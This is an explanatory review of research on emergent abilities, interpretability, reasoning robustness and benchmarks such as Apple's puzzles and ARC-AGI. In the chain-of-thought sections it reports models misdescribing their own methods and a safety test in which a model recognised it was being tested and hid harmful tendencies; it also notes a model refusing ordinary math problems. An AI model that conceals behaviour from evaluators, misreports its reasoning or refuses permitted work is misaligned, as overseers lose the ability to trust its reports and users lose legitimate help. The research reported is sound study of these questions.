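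Even an ability that starts suddenly may be predictable. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took models that were still guessing on a test and trained them further on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. The corner in the curve then appeared in weaker models, and more examples moved it further. They described its position with the formula

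E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

where E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, a and C are constants fitted to the results. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

On four standard tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the actual loss. In some cases it worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the models it was based on. This is encouraging but fairly modest, because Snell and colleagues already knew that larger models had succeeded on these tests. Four times is also a much smaller step than the one from GPT-3's 13-billion-weight model to its largest, which took about thirteen times as much compute. The method also needs a test and often several hundred training examples, which are easy to get for school mathematics and much harder for choosing a good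 research project.

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift from procedural to strategic planning in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but such a shift need not be sudden. If a program rewards only correct final answers, a graph of the rewards can show the same false jumps as exact-match scores.

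But here the metric also affects what the model learns. Suppose a model attempts a problem 64 times and its answers have five tokens, as in the table. At p = 0.2 it will almost certainly fail every time and get no reward to learn from. At p = 0.5 it will succeed about twice, and training can make those successes more likely. All-or-nothing rewards could therefore cause a real acceleration, not just the apparent one that an all-or-nothing test can create.

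### Capability and intelligence

In other sciences, emergence does not have to be sudden. In *Emergence*, a review he revised in July 2026, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny even though its individual atoms are not. He lists discontinuity among many features that people associate with emergence, and writes that nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

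Krakauer and colleagues also don't require emergence to be abrupt, but they require more than a new property. They consider a system's properties emergent if a simpler description can predict its behaviour without tracking every part. Fluid dynamics does this for water by using quantities such as pressure instead of the position of every molecule. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if success at a task came with new, compressed representations inside the network. Test scores alone therefore could not determine whether an ability is emergent, however smoothly or abruptly they rose.

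Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability lets a system solve some kind of problem. Intelligence means using compressed concepts internally to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. A calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic, built in by engineers, but it cannot relate them to each other or adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist can use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", and think that language models at best do more with more. They consider emergent intelligence in language models unproven so far.

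"Unproven" is a fair description, but they go further and see little reason to expect intelligence from models trained to do well on one benchmark after another. Training a network to predict somewhat favors compressed rules, but doesn't guarantee that the network will find them.

The distinction matters for self-improvement, even though faster training code is equally useful whichever kind of system wrote it. If every new skill needs its own large amount of data and training, each round of improvement may take more resources than the last and could do little to speed up the next. A system that applied ideas from one field to another would gain more from each round.

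The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, is more willing to call the abilities of language models truly emergent. He thinks the arguments about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss the point. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but an ability such as recognising cats is spread over a whole network, and nobody can work it out in practice from the individual neurons. He also compares networks to the weather, because both are extremely sensitive to their starting conditions. He cites a finding that changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion can affect the result as much as replacing all the initial weights with new random values.

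He makes a good case that abilities belong to the whole network, but his argument has little bearing on when they appear. Sensitivity to small changes doesn't rule out prediction. Forecasters can predict that July will be warmer than January, even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Scaling laws and the success rates that Zhao and colleagues measured are similarly predictable, even if the result of a single training run is not.

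### Sudden success in long chains of work

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that exact match is a poor guide to how a model develops. But they accept that the best metric depends on what people want. A laboratory that wants a finished experiment may have little use for one that is 90% correct. For that laboratory, an all-or-nothing score measures what matters, and a jump in the score is a real change in what the laboratory can do.

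In the earlier example of a fifty-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raised the success rate from about 0.5% to 61%. The same improvement would add only nine percentage points on a test of single steps, and a steady fall in the loss could easily produce it. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes would succeed more often at every level of per-step accuracy, so their success rate would rise less abruptly.

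The amount of work that models can do without help could therefore grow quickly while every scaling law continues as before. People would have little warning of this unless they measured the individual steps as well as finished projects. But the calculation assumes that all the steps improve together. If one step is choosing which experiment to run, and the model chooses well only half the time, it will succeed in at most half of its projects, however reliable it becomes at the other steps.

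## What the models compute inside

Researchers cannot tell from the loss whether a model has learned a rule or a set of shortcuts, so some study the computation itself. The difference matters for AI research, because shortcuts that work on familiar tasks may fail on new ones.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into probabilities for the next token. Researchers have to find out what the numbers stand for, because nobody decides this in advance.

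One way to find out whether a model's activations contain a piece of information is to train a probe, a small separate program that predicts a fact from the activations. Researchers train it on activations from many texts for which they know the fact, such as which city the text is about. If the probe also succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information. Researchers usually limit the probe to a weighted sum of the activations, because a more powerful one might work out the fact by itself. For example, the moves of a board game determine where every piece is, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from a network that had only stored the moves.

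Even when a simple probe works, later layers of the network may ignore the information it found. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activations while the network is running and check whether the output changes. For example, if a network uses its representation of a white piece to choose legal moves, changing that representation to a black piece should change the moves. If the moves stay the same, the network is probably choosing them some other way. Such interventions can push activations to values that never occur naturally, so the results are most convincing when the output changes to the specific answer the researchers predicted.

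The board game Othello became a standard test case in 2023, when Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The networks never saw a board, but probes could read the positions of the pieces from the networks' activations. Researchers have disagreed since then about how to interpret this. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites one study arguing that the board information is causally connected to what the network does, and another finding that the network's model of the board is fragmented.

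Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that both descriptions can be right, depending on the training data. They compared two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and one on artificially generated games. Both did well with probes and at predicting legal moves. The researchers then took different openings that lead to the same board and checked whether each network allowed the same continuations after them, as it should if it tracks the board. The network trained on artificial games did well, but the one trained on championship games failed for most pairs of openings. It also failed immediately when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones.

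Predicting legal moves is a weak test because it can require very little information about the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the position, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a follow-up by the same group, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an Othello network further to output the whole board. It often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. This suggests that the network had learned enough of the board to predict legal moves, which its original training rewarded, rather than the full board.

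### Unwritten steps and planned rhymes

Othello networks are small and learn a single game. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. A single artificial neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations, so they trained a second network to approximate the model using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they diagrammed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, then tested the diagram by intervening in the original model.

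One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The diagram showed two routes to that answer. One was a direct association, which the model could have learned if "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur together in its training text. In the other, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain.

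The researchers also looked at how the model writes rhymes. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to lead up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. So although the model outputs one token at a time, the computation behind a token can take into account words that come much later.

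These findings show that such mechanisms exist but don't establish how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

### A shared workspace

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader study of newer models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that specialised brain processes work separately and mostly unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of these processes can read. The researchers looked for something similar in language models, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

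The researchers began by looking for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. They measured how a small change in the activations h at a middle layer affects the activations at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a set of activations by J estimates what they tend to contribute to the last layer. The model's usual conversion from activations to tokens then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words. The activations tend to make the model output these words at some point, even if it does not do so in this case. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens because J is an average of Jacobian matrices.

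When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the values of the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps made the expected new answer the model's top choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

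Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" component might already contain some of the answer "8".

Another of their experiments shows why researchers should not rely on probes alone. For 90 two-step questions, they built an ordinary probe for the unspoken concept and split it into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The expressible part explained only 10–15% of the variation in the probe, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the expressible part fixed. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on the answer.

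A model can also use the same information for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the lens showed the name of the language about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

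Anthropic also suppressed the representations that the lens picks out. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still interacted normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". If that is right, Claude works partly by fluent association, as some people say language models do, but it also has a different kind of processing that it needs for harder problems.

The interventions are strong evidence that unspoken concepts affect answers, but weaker evidence for a workspace. In a workspace, many different computations should be able to use the same representation. Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another produced the right answers to questions about the new one in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The lens can also detect only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic was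 studying its own models, though it invited outside commentary, including from two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the method more than the larger claims.

### Exact sums from rough methods

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. One set of features estimates that the sum is about 92. Another set determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. This differs from the method people learn at school, which is to add the last digits, carry the one and add the tens.

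Neither estimating a sum nor computing its last digit is enough alone, but together they always give the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent algorithm. That may be a fair description of the separate parts, but combining them is a general procedure for adding two numbers.

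The parts are also more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active both in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where it could work out the publication year from the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Memorised citations alone would not explain that error. Reusing one method for unrelated subjects is at least a small example of what Krakauer and colleagues expect of intelligence.

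The order of steps is clearer in longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers. Further interventions confirmed that each number mattered in the layers where it appeared. So a model can do the steps of a calculation in the right order even if its method for each step is unusual.

### Good directions from a bad map

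In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues used taxi rides in Manhattan as a task in which a patchwork fails. They trained networks to predict the turns of each trip from its starting point and destination. One set of training routes contained only the shortest paths. A second contained paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, made to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks through the streets. They then tested the networks on new pairs of starting points and destinations.

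| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations from the same place (1 is perfect) | Valid routes | Valid routes when 10% of turns are forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But when two different routes led it to the same intersection, with the same destination, it usually did not allow the same routes onward. Random detours at only 1% of turns reduced its share of valid routes to 69%. The probe results did not reveal these weaknesses.

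Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the directions the random-walk network generated. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers to cross neighbouring streets. As a control, they added errors at the same rate to correct directions. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the network's strange map.

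However, 97% of the random-walk network's routes were still valid when half of all turns were detours, even though its map was incoherent by the researchers' standard. Random walks include many wrong turns and recoveries, which probably helped, although this network was also trained on about three times as many routes as the one trained with traffic. The experiment shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee a robust model of the world, and suggests that more varied training data can produce a better one.

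The paper found similar inconsistency in large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every simple seating puzzle it was given when the clues fixed where everyone sat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed often differed between the two sets.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. Newton's law predicts the same orbits and applies to many other problems. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

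Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it learned to predict them almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if the network had already been using something like Newton's law, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searched for the formula behind those predictions found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems, and the formulas made no physical sense. The best formula for one group was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simpler program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

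In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of this failure on how the data was encoded. Vafa's group had divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, a network treats tokens for neighbouring positions as no more alike than any other two tokens. A probe of the finished network recovered the coordinates only roughly, and without accurate coordinates a network cannot calculate distances or forces.

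Liu and colleagues trained networks on simplified orbits with continuous coordinates, and added noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. When a network could see 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could see only the last two, probes recovered the force better than the dimensions of the ellipse. Two positions a short time apart are enough to predict the third using Newton's law, but too few to fit an ellipse.

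The same kind of network can arrive at Kepler's description or Newton's, and neither is a set of unrelated heuristics. However, the probes show only that the networks contained these quantities, not that they used them. The networks that saw more positions also made more accurate predictions, so choosing the network with the lowest error would have favoured Kepler's ellipses. Predicting data well may therefore not be enough for a model to discover new laws, because the most accurate description of the existing data may not be the most useful one for new problems.

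### Written and actual reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is easier than examining its internal computation, but it shows how the model reasons only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues write that chains of thought often misrepresent a model's internal reasoning.

In the addition experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a misleading explanation of its own method. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In fact it had used the same estimate and last-digit features as before. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through a separate process, so there was no reason for its explanation to match its method.

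Unlike that explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but it may still leave out something important. Researchers can test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. If the model switches to the suggested answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 12 of those 40, its faithfulness rate is 30%.

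This test changes the prompt instead of the activations, so it works even on models whose weights are secret. The rate includes a few answers that would have changed anyway, because models pick tokens partly at random. Even when the chain leaves out the hint, the rest of it may still have affected the answer. A model can also take a suggested answer without reasoning, so the rate may be a poor guide to problems that it can solve only by writing out the steps.

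The Jacobian lens lets researchers compare what a model writes with what it computes more directly. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", while the written text was only about the painting. Such hidden work is limited because a model has a fixed number of layers for each token. Beyond a certain length, a calculation has to continue through the tokens the model writes. The text is then necessary for reaching the answer, even if it describes the calculation incompletely.

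In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had concealed. Someone supervising an AI that does research therefore cannot rely only on reading its reasoning.

### Understanding one task at a time

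Studying what language models compute internally gives no single answer to whether they understand what they are doing. The taxi network trained on shortest paths found routes very well but handled detours very poorly, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used both a shortcut and a two-step inference to answer one question about Dallas. It is more informative to choose a task and examine which changes to it make the model's method fail.

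The same applies to work on AI. A model might have a reliable method for finding bugs in training code, but only rules of thumb for guessing whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a larger one. Its success at finding bugs would then be little evidence of how good those guesses are. It is therefore a mistake to infer from one failure that models only associate, or from one success that they can take over research.

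## Tests designed to separate reasoning from recall

People who cannot look inside a model have to judge its reasoning from its answers, but the model may have worked out a correct answer or seen the same question in training. Researchers therefore change a familiar problem so that it needs the same reasoning but has a different answer. A model that reasons should do about as well as before, while one that relies on recall should do much worse. The comparison is fair only if the new problem is no harder than the old one and the model has understood what changed.

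### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 27 = 72. In base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 73. The procedure is otherwise the same, but the web contains far fewer examples of base-9 addition. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this and ten other altered tasks to test GPT-4 and three other models of the time. One task used "ThonPy", an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. In another, the models had to judge whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. To check that a model had grasped the new rule, the researchers also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9.

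The models did better than guessing on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding does not explain most of its drop in performance. Familiarity explains more, since all four models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, and GPT-4 placed guitar chords best in the most popular of the alternative tunings. Up to sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but did not close it.

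Wu and colleagues found that models that did well on an ordinary task also tended to do well on its altered version. This suggests that some of the skill carries over, and they did not conclude that the models only recite. They also pointed out that some altered tasks may be harder. For example, someone naming the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. They expected people to cope with unfamiliar rules given enough time, but did not test this.

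The models in that study are now more than three years old. The closest thing to a retest is McCoy and colleagues' study of o1-preview. That model performed much better than GPT-4 on rare versions of tasks, though not perfectly.

### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school word problems. Developers have used it so widely that its test questions may have ended up in training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates so that a program could replace the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets.

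Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new ones, as one would expect if some models had seen the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. But some models, including GPT-4o, scored only negligibly lower on the new questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much a model's score varied between sets, by more than 12 percentage points for one model and about 15 for another. Chance could produce a gap of that size. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart, or somewhat less if some questions are much easier than others.

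Adding an irrelevant detail to problems produced a stronger result. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and fell significantly even for o1-preview. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail, often did not help.

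The researchers took this as evidence that models match patterns rather than reason logically. The mistake does look like a habit learned from school problems, where every number usually matters. Such a habit would be a handicap in research, where most available information is irrelevant.

Newer models lose much less accuracy. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) retested the altered questions on 14 models or model settings. It also added a new change that kept the numbers and the answer but rewrote the story, so that a spreading infection might become a spreading rumour. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original GSM8K questions, in percentage points.

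| Model | New names and numbers | New story | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | −3.4 | −6.8 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.9 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −1.3 | −2.6 | −7.6 |

The larger losses in the last two columns are partly due to how Singh and colleagues chose their questions. They tested each candidate question on three older models and applied an extra filter to questions on which all three agreed, because these were likely to be easy. The remaining questions were probably harder than average, so a model could lose points on them without having memorised the originals.

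Irrelevant details also do less damage than they used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and reports that only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the prompt contained distractions. But robustness now differs greatly between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, a math competition for strong American school students. The leading closed models mostly maintained their accuracy, while two open-weight models lost 47% and 53% of theirs on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer rather than because it reasoned badly.

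Some weaknesses persist in recent models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 15 percentage points when it reasoned before answering, the largest drop of any leading system in the comparison. A typing error can remove information that a solver needs, so not all of the drop is due to a failure to reason. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted what programs would do with 99.12% accuracy, but the paper's robustness measure fell by 19.52 on altered versions. That result is more relevant to AI research, which depends on code, although an agent can usually run a program instead of predicting what it will do.

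### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple, including several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, published a study that many people read as proof that reasoning models do not reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
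- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be in the company of someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, with closely matched models that do not, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on and off. The models without the long chain of thought did as well or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi, every model failed almost every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, though most were far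 below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and attributed most of the failures to the design of the experiments. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.

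One of Lawsen's objections was that the largest puzzles in the original experiments needed more output than the models could produce. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model with 64,000 tokens runs out of room at about 12 or 13 disks. In another person's replication, a model had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Apple's group later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the output limit does not explain the failures at eight, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the task with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models and found no answers that had been cut off. Lawsen accepted that models failed well before the limit and suggested that they were stopping before they had to. That would explain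 unfinished lists but not the illegal moves that Apple's group reported, the first of which typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

Lawsen was right about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's group had marked models as failing those cases. The group withdrew them and answered that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen also claimed that models had scored zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible. But *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable crossings "logically impossible" too. A model's statement that a puzzle is impossible is therefore weak evidence that it has worked this out.

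The remaining objection was that the models had to write out solutions they would normally compute with a program. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for firm statistical conclusions. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini run Python on a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan was wrong, but it found the error by simulating the plan and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, with the same tool, produced an invalid solution and did not detect the error.

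Shojaee and colleagues replied that tools defeat the purpose of the test, as if a student used software in an exam on integration. They have a point about the Tower of Hanoi. The program that solves it is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory, so Lawsen's test does not separate reasoning from recall any better than theirs. The large river crossing, though only a single case, is better evidence of reasoning because o4-mini had to discover that its plan was wrong.

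They also asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. But carrying out a procedure by hand and writing a program for it are different skills. Many programmers who could write a Tower of Hanoi program in a few minutes would make a mistake if they had to carry out a thousand moves by hand.

### Errors over a long run

With ten disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%, and errors are independent, it completes a perfect run with probability

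0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

It fails 64% of the time even though it makes only one mistake per thousand moves. The same calculation gives the following success rates for other sizes and accuracies.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 0 | 0.03% | 44% |

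Lawsen used this kind of arithmetic against the Apple study, as did Khan and colleagues. It shows that a sudden collapse does not require a sudden loss of ability, but it doesn't fit the study's numbers very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time. If that means 98% of the time, its accuracy per move was about 99.93%. At the same accuracy it should have solved eight disks about 85% of the time, but by then it had begun to fail badly. Random token choice doesn't explain the collapse either, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when Apple's group made it always pick its most probable token. The models must have become less accurate per move as the puzzle grew.

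*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Its experiments gave models both the plan and the knowledge that a long task required, so only the execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step declined as the task went on, partly because a model is more likely to make mistakes when its input contains its earlier ones. Larger models carried out more steps but were just as prone to this effect, while a chain of thought reduced it.

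The paper's title refers to a consequence of the arithmetic. The number of steps that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

where p is the accuracy per step. This gives 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step can thus make the longest feasible task ten times as long.

A model may fail a run because it has learned no method for the problem, makes a mistake in applying one, ends its attempt early, or lacks a tool it would normally have. Only the first cause would support the claim that models merely recall. When a laboratory leaves an agent to work alone, an uncaught mistake does as much harm as the lack of a method, but mistakes are much easier to fix because a test suite or a second attempt can reveal them.

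### Learning a game without instructions

All these tests use tasks that people have written about at length. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a known task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can always increase that skill with more training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knows, how much experience it needs and how different the new tasks are from the old. By this definition, a chess program trained on millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who learned chess last month, even if the program plays better.

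Chollet turned the definition into a test called ARC, later ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic concepts, such as objects and counting, and have different rules, so remembering other puzzles should be of limited help. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept this format but made the rules harder. By July 2026 the original version was almost solved. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it, according to the report *Claude Opus 5* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

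ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover how the game works, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who finished it. The score compares the number of actions a model uses with that baseline, so a model that tries everything until something works gets a low score. This is close to Chollet's definition, with actions as the measure of experience.

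The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% at release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and, on the same day, 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that determines what information a model receives and what it keeps from one step to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface, and a model has to write notes to retain information. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

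OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With OpenAI's settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

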